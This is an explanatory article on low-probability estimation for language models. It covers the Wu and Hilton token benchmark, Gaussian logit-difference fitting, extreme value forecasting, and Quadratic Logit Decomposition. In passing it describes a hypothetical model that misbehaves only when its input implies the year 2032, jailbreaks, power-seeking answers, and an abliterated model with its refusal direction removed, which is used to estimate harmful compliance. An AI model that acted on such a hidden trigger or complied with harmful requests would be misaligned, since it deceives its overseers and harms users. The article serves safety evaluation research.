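# Estimating the probability of a rare token by extrapolating a language model's logits

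## Rare tokens and the limits of direct sampling

Low-probability estimation means estimating how often a machine learning model will produce a particular output when that output is too rare to appear in any practical number of test runs. A language model takes a text as input and outputs the next token, which is a word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary. It may output one token once in a hundred thousand inputs and another once in a billion, but a modest number of runs on random inputs usually won't show which is rarer.

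Wu and Hilton (2024), then at the Alignment Research Center, posed the problem in this form in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. One family of methods they proposed is tail extrapolation, which they call "activation extrapolation". These methods run the model on ordinary inputs, fit a probability distribution to the numbers it computes, and use that distribution to estimate the chance of an event rarer than any in the sample. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) fixed a bug in the code of the leading method of this kind, re-evaluated the methods, and added their own estimator.

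### From an input to an output token

The models are transformers, the standard architecture for language models. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, divides a transformer's computation into three phases. In the first phase, embedding, a learned table replaces each input token with a vector of d numbers, where d is the width of the model. In the second, the vectors pass through a series of layers. Each layer turns the current sequence of vectors into a new one, using an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a small network that works on each position separately.

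In the last phase, unembedding, the model multiplies the vector at the final position, called the final activation, by a matrix with one column for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit. In the models discussed here, each of the 48,262 logits is a weighted sum of the same 512 numbers in the final activation, with fixed weights.

The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. It makes the probability of token i proportional to exp(Mᵢ/T), where Mᵢ is the token's logit and T is a setting called the temperature. Lowering T concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest logits. At T = 0, the token with the highest logit has all the probability, so the model outputs that token. Researchers call this argmax sampling, although it involves no randomness and the same input always gives the same output.

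In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the work, Hilton (2025) uses "tree" as an example of a target token, the token whose probability of being output is being estimated. Suppose that on some input "tree" has a logit of 6 and its strongest competitor has a logit of 11. The margin, which is the target's logit minus the highest logit among all other tokens, is then −5. At temperature zero, the model outputs the competitor on this input, and it outputs "tree" only on inputs where the margin is positive. A token could therefore be the runner-up on every input, with a substantial softmax probability each time, and never be output.

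Since the model itself is deterministic, all the chance lies in the input. To speak of a probability at all, one has to specify a distribution D over inputs, a recipe exact enough that a computer can draw as many inputs from it as anyone wants. Write t for the target token and Mᵢ(x) for the logit of token i on input x. The quantity to estimate is

p = Pr, over x drawn from D, that Mₜ(x) > Mᵢ(x) for every i ≠ t,

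which is the same as the probability that the margin is positive. The estimate of p is p̂.

The value of p depends on the model, the target token and D. Changing D alone may change p by many orders of magnitude. Only the input is random in the definition of p, whereas some related work estimates probabilities over random outputs. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, for example, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) fix a single prompt, sample the model's response at random, and estimate how often the whole response crosses some threshold, such as a toxicity score.

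### How far counting goes

The obvious way to estimate p is direct sampling. We run the model on n inputs drawn from D and report p̂ = K/n, where K is the number of runs that output the target.

The error of this method follows from elementary statistics. Each run is an independent trial that succeeds with probability p, so K has a binomial distribution with mean np and variance np(1 − p). Dividing by n gives p̂ a mean of exactly p, which makes the method unbiased, and a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). What matters for a tiny probability is the error relative to p itself:

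relative standard error = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np).

The approximation holds because 1 − p is practically 1, so the error depends only on np, the expected number of hits. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 expected hits, or n = 100/p samples. Liu and colleagues say that an event with probability 10⁻⁵ requires around a million samples, which gives ten expected hits and a relative error of roughly 32%.

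The chance of seeing the target at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or about 1 − exp(−np). The table shows this chance for n = 2¹⁶ = 65,536 runs, the budget Wu and Hilton set.

| True probability p | Expected hits in 2¹⁶ runs | Chance of at least one hit | Runs needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.66 | 48% | 10⁷ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.066 | 6% | 10⁸ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.0066 | 0.7% | 10⁹ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.00066 | 0.07% | 10¹⁰ |
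| 10⁻⁹ | 0.000066 | 0.007% | 10¹¹ |

Direct sampling with this budget therefore nearly always gives an estimate p̂ of exactly 0 when p is below about 10⁻⁶. A zero count is decent evidence that p is below 3/n, here about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, because a larger p would produce 65,536 misses in a row less than 5% of the time. But it doesn't indicate how far below. As Wu and Hilton point out, the sample mean cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

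The estimate is hardly better when the token does appear in the sample. The smallest positive estimate is 1/n, about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is about 1,500 times too high for a token with p = 10⁻⁸. About one attempt in 1,500 gives this estimate, and the rest give zero. The average over many attempts is correct, but no single attempt is close to p.

More computing power improves the estimate only slowly. Estimating the probability of a token ten times rarer with the same relative error takes ten times as many runs, and cutting the error for a given token by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many.

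### Why one in a billion can matter

An output this rare matters for two main reasons, which *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes. Deployment may involve far more inputs than testing did, and it may involve different ones.

Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Liu and colleagues cite more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT alone. At that volume, a behaviour with a one-in-a-million probability per message would occur about 2,500 times a day, and one with a one-in-a-billion probability two or three times. A test of 1,000 queries would have a 0.1% chance of showing the one-in-a-million behaviour, even if the test queries came from exactly the same distribution as the real ones. A handful of cases a day may be tolerable for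 most failures, but not for a failure that must never happen.

The second reason is distribution shift, a change between the inputs a model receives in training or testing and those it receives in use. Inputs that were extremely rare can become common. Someone may choose them on purpose, as with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The shift can also happen without an attacker. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves as intended unless its input implies that the year is 2032, in which case it does something entirely different. Convincing evidence of that date would almost never appear in tests run years earlier but would be common in 2032.

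A questioner at the talk raised a weak point in this second argument by asking why a probability measured under one distribution should be informative about a quite different, adversarial one. Hilton answered that adversarial training, the usual practice of searching for bad inputs and training on them, has the same problem, since somebody must first think up plausible situations, but was not sure that this was a good answer. A more concrete suggestion came later in the talk. If nobody can forge a convincing news article from 2032, one can randomise the uncertain details, such as the name of the president, so that a tiny fraction of the articles happen to be convincing. The probability of the bad behaviour under that broad distribution will be minute, but a good estimator could still detect it. This makes the tester's task much easier, but D must still contain some input that triggers the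 behaviour, since otherwise p is zero and even a perfect estimator would report zero.

### The benchmark

Wu and Hilton built a test bed small enough to measure token probabilities by brute force, and Parulekar and Liu reused it. It has three transformers, with one, two and four layers. All three have a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, and were trained on C4, a collection of web text, and CodeParrot, a collection of Python code.

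The inputs come from eight distributions, and in each one every token is independent of all the others. The recipe fixes a length of between 21 and 34 tokens and, for each position, a list of possible tokens with their probabilities. Three of the eight show the range:

| Name | Length in tokens | How the tokens are chosen | Start of a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| hex | 33 | Hexadecimal characters, weighted by their frequency in long random hexadecimal strings | aa5acbf6aad46881… |
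| english | 26 | English words, word pieces and punctuation, weighted by their frequency in English text | ating. is invent School not found from cm… |
| icl | 29 | A fixed pattern of letters, each followed by "for" and a random token starting with that letter | A for American R for Return C for crack… |

The other five consist of capitalised tokens from Python code, sequences of Python tokens that always end in a colon, sequences of Python tokens that always start with "if", a line of screaming in capitals, and Spanish text. Fixed tokens such as the colon do not break the independence rule, since a position can have all its probability on one token.

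Independence is a heavy restriction that makes the english samples incoherent, since each word is drawn independently of the others. But it also makes the exact probability of any input a product of known numbers. Importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution and reweights the results, needs these probabilities. To avoid tuning the methods to the test, Wu and Hilton developed them on four of the distributions and ran them on the other four only after the methods were final.

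For each pairing of a model with a distribution, Wu and Hilton ran the model on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, and recorded how often each token came out. One batch covers the whole vocabulary, since every run produces some token. The benchmark uses these frequencies as reference probabilities in place of the true values, but they are noisy for the rarest tokens, because a token with p = 10⁻⁹ is expected to appear only about four times. Wu and Hilton then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with reference probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. On hex, the two larger models had only 159 and 135 tokens in that range, so all of those became targets. The 24 pairings gave 5,926 test cases in total.

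Each method then gets roughly 2¹⁶ model runs to produce an estimate, 1/65,536 of the number used for the reference value. Wu and Hilton chose this budget so that direct sampling would almost never give a positive estimate. This holds for most of the range of target probabilities, but at the top end the chance of a hit is close to a half. They also wanted the square of the budget, about 4.3 billion, to exceed 10⁹, so that a method able to get n² useful combinations out of n runs could still find hits for even the rarest targets.

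With the same number of runs per target token, the importance-sampling methods take more compute than tail extrapolation. They need new runs for every target, as well as backward passes to compute gradients. Tail extrapolation can use one set of 65,536 runs for all 256 targets.

The setting is artificial, as its designers acknowledge. Anyone worried about one particular token could filter it out, and the failures people fear involve long stretches of text or actions in the world. Parulekar and Liu add that nobody has tested whether their estimator behaves the same way on models of modern size as it does on these small ones. But the benchmark provides thousands of rare events whose frequencies are approximately known, which would be hard to obtain for any more realistic failure.

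Direct sampling also leaves information from each run unused. It records only whether the target token had the largest logit, although each run also produces the margin and all 512 numbers of the final activation. Over 65,536 runs, a target whose logit once came within half a point of the largest without reaching it and a target whose logit never came within twenty points both get a count of zero.

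## Fitting a normal distribution to the gap between logits

Recording the margin on every run keeps some of this information. In symbols, the margin on input x is

m(x) = Mₜ(x) − max Mᵢ(x), with the maximum over all i ≠ t.

If we knew the distribution of margins, we could compute p from it even if no sampled margin was positive. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), the simplest tail extrapolation in Wu and Hilton's comparison, assumes that this distribution is normal.

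GLD runs the model on 2¹⁶ inputs and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the target's margins. The estimate is the area under the fitted normal curve to the right of zero:

p̂ = Pr(N(μ, σ²) > 0) = 1 − Φ(z), where z = −μ/σ

and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For a rare token μ is negative, so z is the number of standard deviations by which the average margin falls short of zero. A z of 4.3 corresponds to a probability of 10⁻⁵ and a z of 6.0 to 10⁻⁹, so the benchmark's whole range of target probabilities fits into less than two standard deviations.

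This makes the estimate sensitive to z, but z is easy to measure. If the margins are normal and z is 5, the standard error of z from 65,536 runs is about 0.014, which changes p̂ by only about 7%. GLD therefore has almost no sampling noise. Its errors come from assuming that the margins are normal, and more runs don't reduce them.

Wu and Hilton's printed definition differs slightly from the one above because it takes the maximum over all tokens, including the target. The difference is then zero when the model outputs the target and negative otherwise, so the probability that it exceeds zero, which GLD is meant to estimate, would be zero by definition. Parulekar and Liu avoid this by leaving the target out of the maximum. The choice hardly affects the numbers, because the two definitions disagree only on triggering inputs (those on which the model outputs the target), and a sample of 65,536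 usually contains none for a rare token.

Wu and Hilton also replace the exact normal area with a formula that has four adjustable constants:

p̂ = exp(−(aμ/(σ + ε))² + b) + c.

The formula comes from the usual approximation for a normal tail, exp(−z²/2)/(z√(2π)). Between z = 4.3 and z = 6.0, the exponential shrinks by a factor of about 7,000, while 1/(z√(2π)) shrinks by a factor of only 1.4, so a constant eᵇ can replace it. With a = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 and ε and c set to zero, the formula closely approximates the normal tail.

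However, Wu and Hilton fit all four constants across the target tokens of an input distribution, using reference probabilities that nobody would have for a token whose probability was unknown. An a below 0.71 makes the tail heavier than a normal one, b multiplies the exponential part by the same factor for every token, c sets a floor, and ε prevents unreasonably small estimates for tokens with a very small σ. In this form, GLD is a rule for converting μ and σ into a probability, and the normal distribution supplies only the rule's general shape. The fit can correct an error that all the tokens share, but not one that varies from token to token, because two tokens with the same μ and σ get the same estimate even if their margins differ in other ways.

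### The same mean and spread with a different tail

If a token's margins have a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 2, then zero is five standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution gives a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁷, or one in 3.5 million, that a margin exceeds zero.

Now suppose that the margins follow a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, shifted and scaled to have the same mean and standard deviation. Student-t distributions are also bell-shaped, but far from the centre their tail probabilities fall as a power of the distance, much more slowly than the normal's. With 5 degrees of freedom, doubling a large distance divides the tail probability by about 2⁵ = 32. The probability of a positive margin is now about 7 × 10⁻⁴, more than 2,000 times the probability under the normal distribution.

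The table gives the number of margins above various levels that one would expect in 65,536 runs.

| Margin above | Standard deviations from the mean | Expected count, normal | Expected count, Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 1 | 10,398 | 8,296 |
| −6 | 2 | 1,491 | 1,616 |
| −4 | 3 | 88 | 384 |
| −2 | 4 | 2 | 117 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.02 | 44 |

Over 97% of the margins lie below −6 in each distribution, and in that range the counts differ by at most a quarter. The two distributions have the same mean and standard deviation by construction, so GLD gives both tokens the same estimate.

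In this example, the sample's 44 hits are enough to estimate the probability directly. The harder case is a tail that changes shape only beyond the largest sampled margin. In a normal sample of this size, the largest value is typically about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean. For a token with z = 6, the estimate of 10⁻⁹ depends on the shape of the curve between 4.2 and 6, where there are hardly any data. A normal curve bends downwards on a logarithmic scale. If the tail instead continued in a straight line from 4.2, p would be 5 × 10⁻⁹, and if the line were half as steep, p would be about 3 × 10⁻⁷. A sample of 65,536 margins could not rule out either of these tails.

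Five degrees of freedom is a realistic choice in that Parulekar and Liu use the same distribution to model each coordinate of the whitened activation just before the unembedding. Whitening is a change of coordinates that gives every coordinate a variance of one and removes the correlations. When they used a normal distribution instead in their tuning runs, the median loss was about five times as high. But a margin combines hundreds of coordinates, and a sum of many independent terms tends to be closer to normal than the terms are. Heavy tails in the coordinates therefore suggest that the margin may also have a heavy tail, but do not determine how heavy it is.

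### The largest of 48,261 competing logits

The same averaging effect is the best argument for GLD. The gap between the target's logit and one particular competitor's is, like the logits themselves, a weighted sum of 512 numbers, so it might well be roughly normal. The margin, however, is the smallest of 48,261 such gaps:

m(x) = min over i ≠ t of (Mₜ(x) − Mᵢ(x)).

Even if every gap is exactly normally distributed, the smallest gap generally isn't. The other token with the highest logit also changes from input to input, so the body of the distribution may reflect gaps to one group of tokens while the tail depends on another group.

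A small artificial example shows how wrong the estimate can be. Suppose a target token has only two serious competitors, A and B, and its logit always equals the average of theirs minus 10. An average cannot exceed the larger of two numbers, so the model never outputs the target and p is exactly zero. Suppose also that half the difference between B's and A's logits is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 6. The target's logit then exceeds A's on about 5% of inputs and B's on a different 5%. Its margin over the larger of the two has a mean of about −14.8 and a standard deviation of about 3.6. A normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation gives the target a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is above the top of the benchmark's range.

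In the 2025 talk, Hilton recalled that he and Wu had tried to model the logits as normal and found that a normal distribution did not capture the tails, which matter for low probabilities. But the normal model had given them a way to split the vector of logits into two pieces, which they could treat as independent without assuming that either was normal. They developed this into Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), which combines pieces from different runs. They kept GLD in the comparison as a baseline, and Hilton said that it and direct sampling were the two weakest methods.

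### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory offers a more principled way to extrapolate a single quantity. It describes the largest values in a sample without assuming a shape for the whole distribution. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, is that if the maximum of n independent draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, converges to a limiting distribution as n grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families.

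A companion result is more convenient for estimating p. Choose a high threshold u and look only at the margins above it. For a wide range of distributions, the amount y by which they exceed u approximately follows

Pr(m > u + y, given m > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ),

where β sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ means a tail that falls as a power, and a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom has ξ = 1/5. A negative ξ means that there is a largest possible value. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−y/β), which is the limit for the normal distribution among others. If k of the n sampled margins exceed a negative threshold u, the estimate is

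p̂ = (k/n) × (1 + ξ|u|/β)^(−1/ξ).

This works well on the Student-t example above. With u = −4, about 384 of the 65,536 margins exceed the threshold. The formula gives 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ with ξ = 0.2 and the β that matches the curve at the threshold, about 1.5. The true value is 6.6 × 10⁻⁴.

The estimate is worse for the normal example. About 88 margins exceed −4, and ξ = 0 with the matching β of 0.61 gives 2 × 10⁻⁶, roughly seven times too high, because a normal tail approaches its limiting form slowly. In practice one would also have to estimate ξ, and with 88 values its standard error is about 0.1. With the same β, a ξ of −0.1 gives 3 × 10⁻⁸ and a ξ of +0.1 gives 9 × 10⁻⁶, so estimates one standard error either side of zero differ by a factor of nearly 300. GLD's sampling error was a few per cent, but much of that apparent precision came from assuming the shape of the tail.

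The theory also requires that the largest sampled margins arise in the same way as the positive ones. Suppose that a token's margins are normal with z = 6, except that one input in a million contains a combination of words that makes the model output the token. Then p is about 10⁻⁶. But 94% of samples of 65,536 contain no such input, so their margins look normal. From those samples, a well-chosen normal curve would give 10⁻⁹, which is a thousand times too low. Any method that uses only the sampled margins, including the formula above, could not detect the combination either.

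### Forecasting the riskiest of many prompts

Jones and colleagues tested extreme value theory on much larger models, but on a different quantity, which they call a prompt's elicitation probability. This is the probability that the model shows a certain behaviour when it samples its reply to that prompt at random. A prompt that the model refuses nearly every time may still have an elicitation probability of, say, 10⁻¹⁰, so each prompt has a measurable level of risk even when no test produces a failure.

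To spread out the small values, they convert an elicitation probability r into a score, ψ = −log(−log r). They then assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction S(ψ) of prompts scoring above ψ is a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in a test set. Setting S to 1/n and solving for ψ forecasts the highest score among n prompts. Setting ψ to a threshold forecasts the fraction of prompts that score above it. Using a straight line amounts to fixing ξ at zero, which avoids estimating the shape parameter from ten points.

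Their comparison method applies GLD's idea to ψ, fitting a normal distribution to all the scores in the test set. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances in the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts to try to obtain instructions. Jones and colleagues made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and checked them against much larger sets. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 2 means a factor of 100.

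| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Normal fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among n prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Fraction of prompts above a threshold, from 100 prompts | 0.84 | 3.31 |
| Fraction of prompts above a threshold, from 1,000 prompts | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply in n prompts, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

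The normal fit did worst on the fraction above a threshold, which is the closest counterpart of p. Jones and colleagues explain that if a method underestimates the highest scores even moderately, it extremely underestimates how often scores cross a given level. The normal fit also did worse with 1,000 prompts than with 100, perhaps partly because, with more prompts to test on, they made forecasts only for rarer events. In any case, a larger sample would only make the estimates of the mean and standard deviation more precise, and the curve would still have the wrong shape.

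The normal fit also underestimated the highest elicitation probability more often than the line did (72% of the time, against 34%), and underestimating is the more dangerous error. A second set of experiments used system prompts, which are standing instructions that give a model a role such as health assistant. The behaviour was choosing a power-seeking or similarly misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question. In these experiments, the average errors for the fraction above a threshold were 1.05 for the line and 4.10 for the normal fit.

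Like ψ, a margin assigns one number to each input, and a failure corresponds to crossing a threshold, so one could fit the same line to a token's ten highest margins. But an elicitation probability describes random replies to one prompt, while a margin comes from a model that always gives the same output for the same input. The token benchmark also requires extrapolating further. Its rarest targets lie more than four orders of magnitude below one in 65,536, whereas Jones and colleagues forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond their test sets.

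Their theoretical case for a straight line is suggestive at best. It rests partly on an analogy with scaling laws, which describe how language models' prediction error falls regularly with more computing power. They compare drawing more prompts and keeping the riskiest to running an optimiser for longer. The theorem on maxima is more general, but it doesn't guarantee a straight line over the distance they extrapolate, because even a normal tail, which belongs to the family they assume, keeps bending downwards.

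*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines when such forecasts fail. It divides the forecast error into random noise, the effect of curvature in the tail, and the effect of kinds of input found in deployment but not in the test set. Noise usually raises the forecast of the highest score, while tails heavier than exponential and missing kinds of input lower it.

On real user prompts marked as toxic, the downward effects were stronger. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and their forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

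Jones and colleagues' forecasts had erred more often in the other direction. The source of the prompts may explain the difference. In their main experiments, they generated all the prompts for each substance by giving one model one fixed instruction, so a test set probably contained most of the kinds of prompt that appeared later. Real users write more varied prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no forecaster that sees only common inputs can predict the scores on rare ones if the common inputs carry little information about them. Their remedy is to retrain the model so that its tail is easier to extrapolate.

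Unfamiliar kinds of input may be less of a problem in the token benchmark than among real users, because the benchmark's recipes are fixed. But these recipes still allow rare combinations of tokens, and a model can respond to a combination in a way that would be hard to predict from the individual tokens.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

A failure too rare to observe in one model may be common in a slightly different one. *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) uses this to estimate how often a model complies with a harmful request. A rollout is one complete sampled reply. The target model is Qwen 3 4B, and the second model is an "abliterated" version of it, made by removing the direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusing.

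At each token of a reply, they run both models and mix the two sets of logits:

mixed logits = α × original logits + (1 − α) × abliterated logits.

Pernice and Aranguri sample the next token from the mixture and repeat. The mixture is the abliterated model, which often complies, at α = 0 and the original model at α = 1. Between these values, they found that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as α rises, when the rate is below about 50%.

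The method starts at α = 0.95 and moves towards the abliterated model in steps of 0.05, with ten rollouts at each step, until at least half the replies comply. It then moves back towards the original model with more rollouts per step, up to 100, and stops when none comply. Finally, it fits a line to the logarithms of the observed compliance rates and extends it to α = 1 to get the estimate.

The reported saving in rollouts depends on how Pernice and Aranguri measured success. They took requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, and kept those with which the original model never complied in 100 rollouts. They split these into requests with which it complied at least once in 100,000 rollouts and requests with which it never did. Their measure was the AUROC, the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen request from the first group a higher estimate than one from the second.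 Their method matched the AUROC of direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer rollouts, and it also beat importance sampling in their tests.

This shows that the method ranks requests well, but the AUROC depends only on order, so it would be the same if every estimate were 100 times too high. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) report a saving of 10 to 20 times for importance sampling with deliberately unsafe versions of a model. However, they compared the estimated probabilities themselves with those from brute-force sampling, so the figure here is not directly comparable with theirs.

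The straight line is an empirical finding from one pair of models, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that it may not hold elsewhere. A reader's comment on their post describes one way it could fail. Suppose the original model calls users "numbskull" once in a million replies and "buffoon" once in 100,000, while the altered model says "numbskull" often and "buffoon" almost never. Mixing in the altered model makes only "numbskull" more common, so extrapolating the line gives an estimate of one insult in a million replies. The true rate is eleven times as high. The data miss the most common cause of failure, as can happen when a test set lacks a kind of input.

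This extrapolation is less similar to extrapolating a token's margin than Jones and colleagues' is. The prompt is fixed, the randomness comes from sampling the reply, and the horizontal axis is the mixing weight α, not a score that varies across inputs. Every point on the line is also an observed failure rate, although in an altered model. One could try the same approach on a rare token by mixing two models and counting how often the token has the highest logit at each α. That would require a second model that outputs the token frequently, and for an arbitrary token such as "tree", someone would first have to make one.

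## Splitting activations in two and recombining them

Unlike GLD, which reduces each run to its margin and has to assume a shape for the distribution of margins, QLD keeps the whole final activation and assumes no shape. It splits each of the n sampled activations into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, including parts from different runs. This gives n² combinations, and p̂ is the fraction of them in which the target token has the highest logit. Hilton illustrates the idea with a red triangle and a blue circle. If colour and shape are independent, someone who has seen these two objects can also expect blue triangles and red circles.

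In their conference slides, Wu and Hilton describe this as a split of the vector of logits, which has 48,262 coordinates. In practice they split the final activation, which has 512. Hilton explained that this makes little difference, because the logits are a linear function of the final activation. Adding two parts of an activation and computing the logits of the sum gives the same result as adding the logits of the two parts.

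### Whitening the activations

The 512 coordinates of a final activation v have different variances and are correlated. If two coordinates always rose and fell together, combining the first coordinate from one run with the second from another would produce activations that never occur. QLD therefore changes coordinates before splitting the activations.

From the n sampled activations it computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, a 512 × 512 table of the coordinates' variances and covariances. It then finds a matrix A such that AAᵀ = Σ and sets

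u = A⁻¹(v − μ), which is the same as v = Au + μ.

The covariance matrix of u is A⁻¹Σ(A⁻¹)ᵀ = A⁻¹AAᵀ(A⁻¹)ᵀ, which is the identity matrix. So every coordinate of u has variance one, and no two are correlated. The average activation maps to the origin, and distances from it are in standard deviations. If there were only one coordinate, with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5, an activation of 35 would become 3.

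Whitening also makes the components of u along any two perpendicular directions uncorrelated. QLD can therefore choose whatever direction it likes for the first part, and the rest of the activation will be uncorrelated with it. (Being uncorrelated is a weaker property than being independent, which is what the method really needs.)

Many matrices satisfy AAᵀ = Σ, but they differ only by a rotation of u, which leaves lengths and angles unchanged. Wu and Hilton use the Cholesky decomposition, a standard way to find a triangular A. They first add a small constant to the diagonal of Σ so that A is invertible even if the activations hardly vary in some direction.

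### The accepting region

Let wᵢ be the column of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token i, so that the token's logit is v·wᵢ. The target t beats token i when v·(wₜ − wᵢ) is positive. In whitened coordinates this condition becomes

gᵢ·u + hᵢ > 0, where gᵢ = Aᵀ(wₜ − wᵢ) and hᵢ = μ·(wₜ − wᵢ).

The points u that satisfy it form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The constant hᵢ is the average gap between the two logits, and the length of gᵢ is the standard deviation of that gap. If the average gap is negative, the origin is outside the half-space, at a distance of −hᵢ/|gᵢ| from its boundary. This distance is the z that GLD would calculate if token i were the target's only competitor.

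The model outputs the target when u is in all 48,261 half-spaces. Their intersection is the accepting region, S, which is convex because every half-space is convex. This means that the straight line between any two points in S stays inside S. So if two activations both make the model output "tree", any weighted average of them does too. S has this simple shape because the model's last step is linear, whereas the set of input texts that produce "tree" has no such regular shape.

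The accepting region accounts for all the competitors together, which a normal curve fitted to the margin cannot do. In the earlier example, the target's logit was always 10 below the average of the logits of competitors A and B, so the model could never output the target, but GLD gave it a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵. In whitened space, the half-space where the target beats A does not overlap the one where it beats B. The accepting region is therefore empty, no combination can fall in it, and p̂ is correctly zero.

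### The shortest accepting vector

QLD still needs a direction along which to split. Wu and Hilton use the direction of what they call the shortest accepting vector, which runs from the origin to the nearest point of the accepting region. Let β be its length and d the unit vector in the same direction (in this section, d does not mean the width of the model).

They find it approximately, by random projection. The search starts with x at the origin. At each step it picks at random one of the half-spaces that x is outside and moves x straight to the boundary:

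x ← x − ((gᵢ·x + hᵢ)/|gᵢ|²) gᵢ.

Moving x into one half-space may take it out of another, but Gubin, Polyak and Raik proved in 1967 that projections of this kind converge to a point in the intersection. That point may be farther from the origin than necessary, so whenever x is in S, to within a small tolerance, the search multiplies it by 0.99 and continues. After 200 steps it stops shrinking x and returns the next point it reaches in S. The search has a limit of 20,000 steps but in practice needs far fewer, and it takes a trivial share of the method's computing time. The bug that Parulekar and Liu fixed was in the tolerance check.

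The method chooses the point in the accepting region nearest the origin because that point would be the most likely activation that outputs the target if the whitened activation u were exactly normal. The probability density of u would then be proportional to exp(−|u|²/2), which falls as the distance from the origin grows.

The same model gives an upper bound on p. Draw a flat surface through the nearest point, perpendicular to d. The whole accepting region must lie on the far side of it. To see why, suppose that some point of S were on the near side. By convexity, S would contain the whole line from the nearest point to this other point. But the line would start by moving closer to the origin than β, and no point of S is that close. So u can be in S only if its component along d is at least β. Under the normal model this component is a standard normal variable, and therefore

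p ≤ Φ(−β).

The bound is at least as tight as the one from any single competitor, because S lies inside every half-space and so β is at least the distance to each of them. Suppose only two competitors matter, and the boundaries of their half-spaces are at right angles, each four standard deviations from the origin. Either competitor alone gives a bound of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The nearest point in both half-spaces is the corner, at a distance of 4√2 ≈ 5.66, which lowers the bound to 7.7 × 10⁻⁹. The exact probability is (3.2 × 10⁻⁵)², or about 10⁻⁹.

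Engineers use the same construction to estimate the chance that a structure fails. They transform the uncertain quantities, such as loads and material strengths, into standard normal variables and look for the point of the failure region nearest the origin. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis* (2020) calls this the "design point" or "most probable point". The first-order reliability method replaces the failure region's boundary with a flat one through the design point. Its estimate is Φ(−β), where β is the distance from the origin to the design point. *CSP-free adaptive Kriging surrogate model method for reliability analysis* (2023) calls β the first-order reliability index.

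In engineering, too, Φ(−β) is an upper bound if the failure region is convex, but convexity may be hard to establish. For one high-dimensional flow problem, *Error analysis for probabilities of rare events with approximate models* (2020) reports results consistent with a convex failure region but does not prove convexity. For a language model, convexity follows from the linear unembedding, but the activations are not normally distributed. The engineers' transformation makes their variables standard normal, whereas whitening only matches the activations' mean and covariances to those of a standard normal distribution. Φ(−β) is therefore not a reliable bound on the real p, and QLD uses only the direction d from the normal model.

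### Counting the pairs

QLD now splits each whitened activation into a part along d and a remainder perpendicular to it:

a⁽ⁱ⁾ = (d·u⁽ⁱ⁾) d and b⁽ⁱ⁾ = u⁽ⁱ⁾ − a⁽ⁱ⁾.

The first part is a single number times a fixed direction, while the remainder can vary in the other 511 dimensions. The estimate is

p̂ = (number of pairs (i, j) for which a⁽ⁱ⁾ + b⁽ʲ⁾ is in S) / n².

The pairs with i = j are the original activations, and all the others are synthetic. With n = 65,536 there are about 4.3 billion pairs, the same as the number of runs used for each reference probability. Testing each pair separately would be slow, but the convexity of S allows a faster method.

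Take one remainder b and add different multiples of d to it. The resulting points lie on a straight line, and a line can pass through a convex region only once. So for each b there is a single interval [ℓ, r] such that the combination is in S exactly when the multiple a is between ℓ and r. To find the interval, QLD writes the condition for each competitor as an inequality in a:

(gᵢ·b + hᵢ) + a(gᵢ·d) > 0.

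This sets a lower limit on a if gᵢ·d is positive and an upper limit if it is negative. The highest lower limit is ℓ, and the lowest upper limit is r. If ℓ is greater than r, no value of a satisfies all the limits for this remainder.

QLD also sorts the n sampled values of a once. For each remainder, it can then use binary search to count how many of them lie between ℓ and r.

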